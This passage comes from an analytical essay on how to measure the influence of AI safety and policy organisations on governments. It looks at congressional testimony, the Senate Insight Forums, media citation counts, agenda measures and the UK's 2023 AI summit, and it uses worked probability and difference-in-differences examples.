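Committee staff suggest witnesses and members of the majority party may add their own, but the chair makes the final decision. Since 1970 the minority party has also had the right to call witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Ban and colleagues note that committees sometimes want a range of views and sometimes want witnesses who all support one view. A chair can use testimony to learn about a subject, promote her party's programme, or build a case for a bill she already supports.

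To separate these purposes, they compared House hearings that had a bill attached with hearings that did not. They reasoned that a chair who has not yet put forward a bill has no public position to defend and is freer to learn. Committees called relatively more federal officials, corporations, think tanks and universities when there was no bill. When there was one, committees called relatively more labour unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose members would be affected and might vote accordingly.

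They also checked whether different types of witness provide different information. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they measured the share of each witness's words that came from a list of words associated with analysis. Officials and people from think tanks and universities scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups scored lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The measure is crude, since a witness can use analytical vocabulary without offering much analysis, but the ranking is what one would expect.

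Think tank testimony seems to be concentrated in agenda-setting and early drafting. But *Learning about legislative learning*, a LegBranch post about research on environmental organisations, concludes that their expertise gives them privileged access when Congress is considering actual legislation. AI advocacy groups might resemble environmental groups more than they resemble Brookings. If so, hearings on bills would be the better place to look for them.

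Party control also affects who gets invited. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses at legislative hearings was 2.6 percentage points lower. Committees made up some of the difference from think tanks and universities, whose share was two points higher, an increase of about a fifth on their average of 9.3 per cent. A midterm election could therefore bring a think tank more invitations even if neither its work nor its reputation in Congress had improved. *Hearings on the Hill*, a later book by Ban, Park and You, argues more generally that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape the information legislators collect.

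The number of invitations can also fall for reasons unrelated to the experts. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and emerging technologies since the 1970s. Ban and colleagues compared the office's two heaviest users, the committees on energy and commerce and on science, with the other committees. The share of witnesses from think tanks and universities at those two committees dropped by at least 24 per cent, although they might have been expected to call more outside experts to replace the office.

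Their explanation is that finding good technical witnesses takes expertise, and the committees had just lost the people who had it. The affected group included only two committees, so something else peculiar to those two might account for the drop, but the explanation is still plausible. If it is right, a fellowship programme that places someone who knows the field on a committee's staff could increase the number of AI experts who testify, even if the experts themselves try no harder to do so.

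### Speeches and hearings favour different think tanks

Think tanks testify before congressional committees, and members also cite them in speeches on the floor of the House or Senate. Lerner (2018), in *Getting the message across*, compared the two. He estimated each think tank's left-right position from its board members' political donations, then related that position to its citations in floor speeches and its invitations to testify.

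Members of Congress cited the more extreme think tanks more often in speeches, while committees called the more moderate ones more often to testify. A likely reason is that members giving speeches want support for positions they already hold, whereas a hearing includes members of the other party, who can question witnesses and try to discredit them. A ranking of think tanks by "influence in Congress" could therefore look quite different depending on whether it used speech citations or testimony.

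Lerner's scale doesn't transfer easily to AI policy. An organisation that wants to ban the development of superintelligence has an extreme position on AI, but its board may give money to both parties or to neither. Committees avoid the far left and far right, but that doesn't establish whether they also avoid such organisations.

Lerner also offers a theoretical reason to expect any one appearance to have little effect. If both parties bring experts, the experts largely offset each other, like the two lobbies in the earlier example, so one more testimony changes little. But if one party stopped bringing experts, its members would find it hard to argue their case.

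### Twenty-one witnesses on AI

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most detailed study of testimony on AI, but it examines only six hearings. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held these hearings, on "Oversight of AI", in 2023 and 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired them. They covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. In total, 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony.

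Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Her own table of witnesses is less clear-cut, because several have mixed labels.

| Rule for counting a witness as tech industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Tech industry is the only label | 8 | 38% |
| Also count people with a second label, such as academia | 11 | 52% |
| Also count people who formerly worked in the industry | 13 | 62% |

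Elsewhere Leach gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen participants, but the table lists 21 people. The technology industry was the largest group, but whether it was a majority depends on how participants are counted.

Helen Toner is the hardest witness to classify. When she testified in September 2024, she was a director at CSET, the Georgetown research institute. She had left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Leach labels her "Academia, formerly Tech Industry". Both parts are defensible, since CSET belongs to a university and OpenAI is an AI company. But a search for AI policy organisations using these labels would miss her. The loosest rule in the table would also count her as an industry witness, even though she was at odds with OpenAI's chief executive.

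The number of AI policy organisations that testified is none, one or two out of 21, depending on how the researcher classifies witnesses. If a university institute counts as academia, Toner is not counted. If the researcher classifies witnesses by employer, CSET counts. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy may count as a second, because David Evan Harris advised it as well as holding a post at Berkeley, and Leach labels him "Academia, formerly Civil Society". The table includes no representative of an AI safety organisation.

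Counting only the witnesses who work for AI policy organisations would badly understate how much US senators heard about catastrophic risk. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both professors, testified at a Senate hearing in July 2023. Both had signed the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. An organisation's ideas can reach a hearing through people it does not employ.

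Two of Blumenthal's three witnesses at that hearing had signed the letter, so supporters of a pause had excellent access. He nevertheless dismissed the pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen" and comparing the development of AI to a gold rush.

None of the 21 witnesses in the table was a federal official, although officials make up a quarter of all witnesses in the data that Ban and colleagues collected. The subcommittee may have thought that few people in government understood the newest systems. Companies supplied more of the witnesses than any other group.

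In the main part of her study, Leach grouped passages of testimony, each one to six lines long, into themes to see which assumptions about AI recurred. Her approach draws on Lukes's idea that power can work by shaping what people want. She found three assumptions that industry witnesses often expressed and senators often shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies developing it are advancing American values.

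Her best evidence is a claim that Altman made with a qualification and Blumenthal later made without it. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the "enormously productive uses" of AI. The order of events is consistent with him picking up the claim from Altman, though he could have heard it in many other places.

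Another of her examples fails the hoop test from process tracing because the events happened in the wrong order. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, told the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing, so he can't have learned it from Dally's testimony. One of the grandest claims also came from outside industry. Russell, one of the best-known academics warning about AI, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

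Leach's study shows that industry witnesses and senators shared these assumptions. This agreement is a kind of preference attainment, and the senators may have held the views before they invited anyone. Leach gives representative quotations but does not count how often each assumption appeared, so her study cannot show that these views dominated the hearings. Still, her method can show whether legislators repeat what they hear, which a tally of witnesses would miss.

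### The Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. The forums were closed, but participants' written statements later became public. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

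Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, kept a running record of who attended. Of the 108 participants in the first six forums, 44 (about 41 per cent) came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. "Civil society" here includes think tanks of the left and right, labour unions and civil-rights groups. By the seventh forum, 13 of the 127 participants had come from unions.

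Miller's categories also seem to shift a little. She describes the last forum, on national security, as perhaps the least balanced, with two civil-society groups and one union as counterweights to the technology and defence industries. But the 21 participants also included staff of three think tanks (CSET, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for a New American Security), whom she presumably did not regard as counterweights. That may be fair, but it sorts people by their views rather than their employer, and a table of sectors shouldn't mix the two.

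Even the number of people at the first forum is uncertain. Miller gives 22 participants, while the official list from the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the forum's four hosts, has 31 names. The official list seems to include nine second representatives of organisations, such as Nick Clegg alongside Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which would explain the difference. Across all nine forums, the official lists contain 174 names but 169 different people, because five attended twice.

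By number of seats, AI safety organisations look marginal, with at most three out of 174. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended the forum on innovation, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, attended the forum on risk. The Legal Priorities Project, which did legal research on long-term risks, might count as a third. CSET also sent two people, but it is not mainly concerned with catastrophe.

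The forum on risk on 6 December 2023 had 17 participants. Seven came from companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Four were academics, one represented a union body, and the other five came from think tanks and non-profit groups, counting CSET as one. Schumer opened by giving each participant up to thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities of a disastrous and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities in every area.

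When senators asked for the probability of doom, Bourgon gave a double-digit percentage. He told Miller he was encouraged that they took the subject seriously enough to ask. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on people's decisions. He also observed that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Other participants wanted more attention to discrimination and disinformation, and argued that dealing with present harms would also reduce the risk of later ones.

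A count of seats does not show who was listening, so a place at the first forum and one at the eighth would each add one to an organisation's total. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, where the guests included Zuckerberg, Altman and Elon Musk. Apart from the four hosts, only two senators attended any part of the eighth, on risk, though Miller reports that the room was unusually full of guests and congressional staff.

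### From the forums to the roadmap

The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024, which can be compared with what they had heard. Their most concrete proposal was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. According to the official summary, everyone at the second forum had agreed on funding at that level.

The figure originally came, however, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which had issued its final report in 2021. Schmidt also attended two of the forums. At most, the participants helped to confirm a number that was already in circulation. If anyone deserves credit for it, the commission has a better claim than they do.

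The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group addressed several concerns of AI safety organisations. The senators asked companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They encouraged committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, to work out when the government should require evaluation before release, and to support funding for the US AI Safety Institute. They also wanted committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and develop a policy on that basis.

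Nearly all of the senators' roadmap is advice to others. The senators recommended that committees "consider", "explore" or "develop a framework", and did not themselves propose a duty to evaluate models. Some participants in the first forum had called for a new agency to regulate AI, but the roadmap does not propose one. It also does not support a pause, although Tegmark, Bengio and Russell had all taken part in the forums.

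AGI appears in a document with majority leader Schumer's name on it, but the risk forum could not have put the subject on his agenda, because he had already announced in June 2023 that one forum would deal with "doomsday scenarios". The forum may have affected the details, such as the request to look for substitute measures where tests can't assess a system's abilities directly. The official summaries don't help to settle this, because they attribute opinions to "some participants" or "several participants" and never to a named person.

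Earlier sessions left even less of a public record. In the summer of 2023 the same senators arranged three AI briefings for their colleagues, the last of which was the first classified briefing for all senators on AI alone. The roadmap does not list the speakers. If an expert changed a senator's mind at one of these briefings, a researcher relying on hearing transcripts and the forum lists would credit someone else or no one.

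### What a rising count is worth

A chair's power to choose witnesses makes testimony weak evidence of influence over that chair. In the invented case of the incident-reporting law, suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that the organisation persuaded the chair to support the law. She then learns that the organisation testified for it before the chair's committee. If the claim is true, she thinks there was a 0.8 chance of such an invitation. But a chair who already supported the law would also have wanted a friendly expert, so the chance is perhaps 0.7 if the claim is false. The new probability is:

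(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.73 ≈ 0.33

The testimony has barely changed her view. It might still have influenced other members of the committee, or made a sympathetic chair's work easier, as Hall and Deardorff describe. To find out, the researcher would have to look at what those people did afterwards. Ban and colleagues cite earlier research in which information from hearings affected the content of bills.

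Hearings also differ too much in importance for a simple count of appearances to measure influence well. An organisation could testify at twenty exploratory sessions without changing any law, then appear once before a committee about to amend a bill and persuade it to close a large loophole. The count would give the twenty sessions twenty times the weight of that one hearing.

A rising number of witnesses from an organisation shows that committee staff know it and expect its witnesses to be useful, or at least acceptable, although press coverage may also raise the number. The evidence is stronger if the organisation's share of AI witnesses rises too, and stronger still if both parties invite its witnesses, because a single friendly chair can't then explain the invitations. Repeat invitations from the same committee suggest that its staff found the earlier testimony worth hearing. For AI policy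 organisations, the Oversight of AI hearings and the Insight Forums provide only a baseline from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show whether access has grown since.

The transcripts are probably more useful than the totals. They record what an organisation asked for and when, which private briefings seldom do, so they provide the dates needed for a hoop test. If a draft bill already contained the proposal before the hearing, a researcher would still want to know what the organisation had told the committee's staff beforehand.

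## Media citations and the government's agenda

Media citations are easier to count than testimony because a newspaper database can quickly return thousands of them. They are also further removed from government decisions, because a journalist rather than a legislator chooses the source. The journalist may want an expert opinion, a lively quotation or someone who disagrees with the minister. Coverage influences government only if it changes what officials pay attention to and that attention then changes what they do.

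### Counting citations

To count citations, a researcher chooses news outlets, a period and a list of organisations, then searches for the organisations' names. Bland (2020), in *Predators and Principles*, a doctoral dissertation on American think tanks, used the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. He set out to count articles that think-tank staff wrote, articles that used them as sources and references to their research, excluding advertisements, stock quotes and obituaries. He warns that journalists go back to sources they already know, that they meet more people from nearby institutions, and that an article may mention a person's former employer long after the person has left.

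A simple count of media citations also gives criticism the same weight as praise. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in which critics complained that groups funded by Open Philanthropy were steering Congress's attention towards speculative dangers. The article names RAND, CSET and the Horizon fellowship programme many times. Each could count it among its media citations, although several people quoted in it wanted these organisations to have less influence.

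Raw totals favour big organisations, so some researchers divide by budget:

citations per million dollars = citations in a year / annual budget in millions of dollars

Suppose a research institute with a budget of $40 million gets 800 media citations in a year, and an advocacy group with a budget of $2 million gets 100. The institute gets 20 citations per million dollars and the group gets 50. A donor who wants publicity might prefer the group, though the ratio is an average and doesn't show how many more citations another million dollars would bring. A researcher who wants to know whose views an official is likely to come across should use the raw totals, since the institute has eight times as many citations.

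Dividing citations by an organisation's total budget can also mislead when it works on subjects other than AI. RAND spent about $666 million over two years in Bland's data, much of it on other subjects. Dividing its AI citations by that sum would make it seem to get very few for its size. Dividing by what RAND spent on AI would be fairer, if that figure could be found.

In the best-known count, published in 2000, the political scientists Andrew Rich and Kent Weaver counted mentions of 51 think tanks in six national newspapers. According to *Wonk If You Love Policy*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their article, the three most-cited think tanks in five of the six newspapers were Brookings, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, which together accounted for a third or more of all mentions. The exception was the conservative *Washington Times*, where Brookings came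 fifth.

Think tanks based in Washington received most of the mentions, from 69 per cent in the *New York Times* to 86 per cent in *USA Today*. Those that worked on state policy received less than two per cent in five of the papers, even though they were the fastest-growing type. Larger budgets don't fully explain Washington's advantage. Bland reports that, in Rich and Weaver's data, Washington think tanks got 1.93 times as many citations per million dollars as the others. An AI policy organisation might therefore raise its citation count by moving from California to Washington, even if its research stayed the same. The move might also increase its influence, since members of Congress are in Washington, but the extra citations wouldn't prove that it had.

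The results also depend on the choice of newspaper. Conservative think tanks received 29 per cent of the mentions in the *New York Times* and 62 per cent in the *Washington Times*, while liberal ones received at most 13 per cent in any of the six newspapers. Rich and Weaver linked visibility to money, which non-liberal think tanks in Washington found easier to raise. Heritage's 1996 budget was $24.2 million, 11 times that of the liberal Worldwatch Institute.

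Newspapers are a smaller part of the news than they were in the 1990s. In *Measuring Think Tank Performance*, Clark and Roodman (2013) ranked think tanks by combining citations in traditional media, new media and academic work. They claimed only that a modest effort could improve on existing rankings, not that their method was comprehensive or perfect. They called their measure an index of public profile, which is a more accurate name than "influence".

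Anyone building a combined index has to decide how much weight to give each kind of citation. Research institutes such as CSET will tend to rise if academic citations count for more, and campaigning groups will tend to rise if social media does. No choice of weights is neutral, because each kind of citation reaches different people.

### Do visible think tanks have better access?

Bland tested whether think tanks with more coverage also testify more often. He counted 321 appearances by staff of 35 American think tanks before congressional committees from January 2017 to January 2019. The median think tank made five, while Heritage, the American Enterprise Institute and the Center for Strategic and International Studies together made more than a third of the appearances.

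He then calculated the correlation between testimony and other measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with testimony |
|---|---|
| Citations in the *Wall Street Journal* | 0.75 |
| Citations in all three newspapers | 0.74 |
| Twitter followers | 0.67 |
| Tweets per month | 0.67 |
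| Budget over two years | 0.47 |
| Newspaper citations per million dollars | 0.05 |

In the last row, think tanks with more media coverage testified more, but those with the most coverage relative to their budgets did not. Presumably committee staff invite organisations they have heard of, regardless of how much those organisations spent to become known. Adjusting citations for budget may therefore make them worse at predicting access.

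Bland also added three of the measures to a regression one at a time. Tweets per month accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in testimony. Adding Twitter followers, adjusted for the age of the account, raised this to 50 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Adding *Wall Street Journal* citations raised it to 67 per cent. Among think tanks with similar Twitter figures, each extra citation in the *Journal* was associated with about 1.1 more appearances before Congress.

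Coverage may follow testimony, since journalists report on hearings and remember good witnesses, or a strong reputation could bring both. One more article in the *Journal* therefore may not earn one more invitation to testify. Money is a less likely explanation than it first seems, because Bland's published correlations imply that newspaper citations and testimony would still correlate at about 0.7 among think tanks with equal budgets.

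His design has other weaknesses. He chose many of the think tanks because committees often invited them, so we can learn little from the sample about organisations that Congress ignores. He preferred the *Journal* to the other newspapers partly because it had the strongest correlation with testimony, which makes the model look better than it would on new data. His Twitter figures run to March 2020, more than a year after that Congress ended, so they include some tweets posted after the testimony they are meant to predict.

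Even a perfect version of this study would connect visibility to access, not to influence. In April 2023, for example, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed several people a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. According to RAND, he made that request because the proposal was unfinished. A media count would have missed the proposal until Politico obtained the email. Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later included licensing in a legislative framework, but this doesn't prove that Alstott influenced them, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to adopt it.

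The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, by contrast, was probably the most widely reported act of any AI safety organisation in 2023, but no government imposed the six-month pause it asked for. Its supporters can reasonably claim that it changed the agenda instead, and researchers can partly test that claim.

### Measuring the agenda

To measure a government's agenda, researchers count what official attention produces, because nobody can observe the attention itself.

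Speeches are the most sensitive measure, because a minister can add a paragraph on AI overnight, but they take so little effort that they are weak evidence of a change in priorities. Hearings are stronger evidence, since committees have limited time and must set aside other topics to discuss AI. Bills identify a problem and usually propose a remedy, though members of Congress introduce many that they know will not pass. Strategy papers commit whole departments and usually involve many people, so a change in one means more than a change in a speech. However, they appear so rarely that a researcher may have only one from before an event and one from after it.

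Shares are usually a better measure than totals. The number of hearings a parliament holds on AI may double only because it is holding twice as many hearings overall.

A before-and-after test compares one of these measures before and after an event. Suppose ministers give 50 speeches on technology in the three months before an open letter and 50 in the three months after it. Four of the earlier speeches mention extreme risks from AI, and 14 of the later ones do. The share has risen by 20 percentage points, from 8 to 28 per cent.

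Some of this may reflect growing general interest in AI, so the researcher also looks at a subject that the letter did not mention, such as discrimination by AI systems. Suppose the number of speeches mentioning discrimination rose from 10 to 16, or by 12 points. Subtracting this from the first rise leaves 8 points that general interest in AI doesn't explain. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

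The calculation assumes that the letter had no effect on mentions of discrimination, the comparison subject. But critics of AI safety organisations claim that attention to extreme risks displaces attention to discrimination. Suppose mentions of discrimination would have risen by 20 points, to 20 speeches, without the letter. Then general interest would account for all of the rise in mentions of extreme risk, and the 8 points would measure only how much the letter had reduced mentions of discrimination.

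The timing of a letter also makes its effect hard to measure. Organisers tend to publish when a subject is already in the news, so attention might have gone on rising anyway. They may also brief officials and collect signatures for weeks beforehand, in which case some of the effect falls in the "before" period and the test misses it. A model release, an accident or an international summit in the same weeks could also raise attention. Governments also change their vocabulary. If a department starts to call its work on reliability "AI safety", searches for that phrase will find more results even if the department is paying no more attention to the subject.

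A comparison with another country can help with some of these problems, because a new chatbot arrives in both countries at about the same time. It helps less in measuring the effect of an open letter, because people in the other country can read the letter too.

### Britain in 2023

The British government seems to offer a clear case. In March 2023, its white paper on AI (a formal policy proposal) briefly mentioned existential risk as something that a new central function would monitor. By November, the country had hosted a world summit on AI safety and founded an AI safety institute. Two open letters appeared during or close to this period.

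| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce and publishes its white paper; the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
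| 26 October | Sunak quotes the extinction statement in a speech and announces a safety institute |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park; the institute takes over from the taskforce |

The pause letter asked AI developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months, and governments to step in if they refused. The extinction statement, by contrast, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

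None of the pause letter's requests were met, while the extinction statement was so general that almost any summit could count as a success. Measuring preference attainment would therefore favour the extinction statement because it was vaguer.

UK officials were already paying more attention to the most capable AI models before the pause letter than the usual account suggests. The government's white paper gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk, and promised to monitor such risks. It said that it would be premature to regulate foundation models, meaning large models that people can adapt to many tasks. But it raised the possibility of tracking the computing power used in training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. The white paper and the pause letter appeared in the same month, so officials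 must have written most of this before the letter came out.

### The case for the organisations

The best evidence that AI safety organisations mattered comes from a government press release. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published on 7 June, says that "last week" dozens of experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. The extinction statement had made the same comparisons eight days earlier. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) also connects the summit with the statement, describing policymakers in June as "in a state of panic" after the statement came out.

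Sunak was still using the statement in October, when he quoted it in the speech announcing the safety institute, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023). Yet in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that in his heart he wanted to give a speech about its opportunities.

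The ideas may have spread more through people than through documents. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote a widely read article in the *Financial Times* warning of a race to "God-like AI". In June the government made him chair of the taskforce, and he cited the extinction statement when he called for researchers to join. In September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce and named several outside partners, including the Center for AI Safety.

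The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, also had good access. That summer it worked on a paper about regulating "frontier" models with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that began in Oxford, and with staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to a CLTR memo, the think tank presented the paper to the Prime Minister's AI advisers at 10 Downing Street. CLTR also arranged for its head of AI policy to spend a day a week in the responsible department before the summit. In September the government announced that the summit would focus entirely on frontier AI.

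### The rival causes

ChatGPT is the most obvious alternative explanation. Existential-risk groups in Britain had already been petitioning the government for years about pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, with less success. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said in 2023 that he wasn't sure the groups had got any better at lobbying. He thought the world had got worse. His testimony is unusually credible because he had good reason to claim credit for his side. If the groups' effort and skill stayed roughly constant while their success grew, something else probably explains the change.

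CLTR took a similar view in public. In its response to the white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), it wrote that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March" and listed heightened concern about risks to society among the developments. But an event can open a policy window, in Kingdon's sense, without determining which proposal is adopted.

The AI companies are a second rival cause. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

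The government's announcement of the summit also gave companies prominence. It quoted supportive remarks by five executives, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British firm Faculty, and none by anyone from an AI policy organisation. Companies had their own reasons to welcome the summit, since it treated them as partners in solving the problem. The press office may only have chosen the names it thought would impress readers, but the choice fits poorly with the idea that AI safety organisations were in charge.

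The government also had its own reasons to take an interest in AI safety. In the June announcement it called Britain a world leader in AI, claimed that leaving the European Union let it act more quickly, and publicised new offices and investment by AI companies. It also noted that G7 leaders had agreed in May on the need for a shared approach. A prime minister who wanted a distinctive role for Britain could have found AI safety attractive without believing that extinction was likely. By September, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers were describing Britain as a world leader in "responsible, safe AI innovation".

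ChatGPT and the extinction statement reached every other government too, so they alone can't explain why the summit took place in Britain. Britain differed in having DeepMind's headquarters, a prime minister interested in technology, a government looking for a role after Brexit, and several existential-risk institutes within easy reach of Whitehall. All four may have helped, but one case is not enough to tell how much each mattered.

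### Testing the claims

It is easier to test what the organisations achieved if the claim is divided into smaller ones.

Sunak discussed existential threats with three AI executives on 24 May, before the extinction statement was published, so the claim that the statement put existential risk on his agenda fails a hoop test. Defenders of the claim might answer that the organisers were already collecting signatures and that the executives may have known about the statement when they met him. But any influence would then have come through the executives, who could have raised the subject without it.

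The timing of the pause letter fits better. It appeared two months before that meeting and drew enormous coverage, so it may have made existential risk a respectable topic for a prime minister. But ChatGPT and GPT-4, the more powerful model that OpenAI released in March, also came out before the meeting, which makes any effect of the letter hard to separate from theirs.

Another claim is that the extinction statement led Sunak to call the summit. Here the dates fit, and the government mentioned the statement when it announced the summit. Suppose a researcher gives the claim a starting probability of 0.2, because governments rarely plan such events in eight days. If the claim is true, she thinks there was a 0.9 chance that the announcement would mention the statement. But a press officer would be tempted to mention such a famous warning anyway, so she puts the chance at 0.6 if the claim is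 false:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

The mention makes the claim only slightly more likely. Dated minutes would be far more useful. If officials first proposed a summit in early May, the statement cannot have been the reason. A first draft of the plan dated 31 May that gave the statement as its justification would be close to conclusive evidence for the claim.

A third claim is that Hogarth and the people around him turned the taskforce towards safety. Ministers had originally described it as a way to build British capability in foundation models, and under Hogarth it put much more emphasis on safety. But this change had also begun before his appointment in June. On 24 May the government was already saying that the taskforce would advance approaches to AI safety. Hogarth may well have pushed the change further and faster, since a chair can choose whom to hire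 and what to test.

According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute put the taskforce on a permanent footing. The government had announced the taskforce before the white paper, and by 24 May it had £100 million. The organisations therefore cannot claim that the extinction statement led to the taskforce or its budget, though they have a better claim to have influenced what the taskforce became.

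The same goes for the word "frontier". The government had already used it in June, when it announced that the summit would consider risks "including frontier systems", so CLTR's paper did not introduce it. But the government narrowed the summit from AI in general to frontier AI alone after CLTR's presentation in Downing Street. That timing is consistent with CLTR having influenced the decision, as are its documented access and the match between the paper's subject and the summit's narrower focus. The companies whose staff worked on the paper wanted much the same thing, so they may deserve credit as well.

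On this evidence, the extinction statement probably gave Sunak words and political cover for a concern he had already taken up. The organisations seem to have had more influence over the summit's scope and the taskforce's staff than over the decision to act. None of this would show up in a count of citations. The government disputed that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to many AI safety organisations, had shaped its policy, but this denial is weak evidence because governments seldom admit to being led by outside groups.

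### Washington and the charge of crowding out

In the United States, the main complaint in 2023 was that AI safety organisations were too successful at setting the agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that their focus on existential dangers would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that Congress gives technology "one shot" and then moves on, so attention to one problem might leave others neglected.

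Other journalists soon repeated Politico's story. Within about a week, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune*'s AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". A researcher who counted this as separate evidence would be counting Politico's reporting twice.

The organisations and their funder rejected the complaint. RAND's spokesman said that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Open Philanthropy pointed out that it also supported people who did not share its concern about catastrophe.

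To show that AI safety organisations crowded other harms off the agenda, a critic has to establish that attention to extreme risk rose, that attention to other harms was lower than it would otherwise have been, and that the first caused the second. The Senate's programme in 2023 and 2024 gives this claim only limited support, because other harms stayed on the agenda. One of the nine Insight Forums dealt with doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with subjects such as work, elections and privacy. Blumenthal's six hearings included one on journalism and one on election deepfakes.

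A weaker version of the complaint could still be true. Senators may have attended a forum on privacy and come away worried about extinction. Congress might also have acted on discrimination if nobody had been talking about superintelligence, but it passed no major law on either, which suggests that the obstacles were more general. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, still holds that existential concerns became the main focus in 2023 and often drew attention away from making new rules and enforcing existing laws.

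The AI Now Institute also describes how, in fifteen months, Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision, as power shifted towards people who wanted less regulation. By 2024 IBM and Meta, supported by Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, were leading a loose campaign to convince Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would help China.

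Some legislators had changed their tone. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. A year later he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House task force on AI, called licensing the wrong path and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers. IBM and its allies had been talking to him for months, but he may have needed little persuading, since lobbyists' best contacts are usually people who already agree with them.

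The companies had more people. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 3,410 lobbyists working on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. The 2023 figure counts lobbyists once for each client, and represents 2,136 different people. It also includes anyone who lobbied on AI for any purpose, so it doesn't measure the size of a campaign against safety rules. But the growth began in the year when AI safety organisations were said to be taking over policymaking in Washington.

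Most of this lobbying looked more like teaching than pressure. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said he was "pushing on an open door" because members of Congress wanted to be educated. Hall and Deardorff would call this a subsidy. AI policy organisations also explain AI to congressional offices, so a company that does the same may be taking their place as well as promoting its own views.

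The reversal is evidence about what had happened in 2023. Lawmakers' concern about extreme risk weakened in 2024 even though AI safety organisations were still active and many of their funders were wealthy. The organisations' work was not enough to keep the subject high on the agenda once the novelty of ChatGPT had faded and richer groups were arguing against them. But concern might have fallen further without that work.

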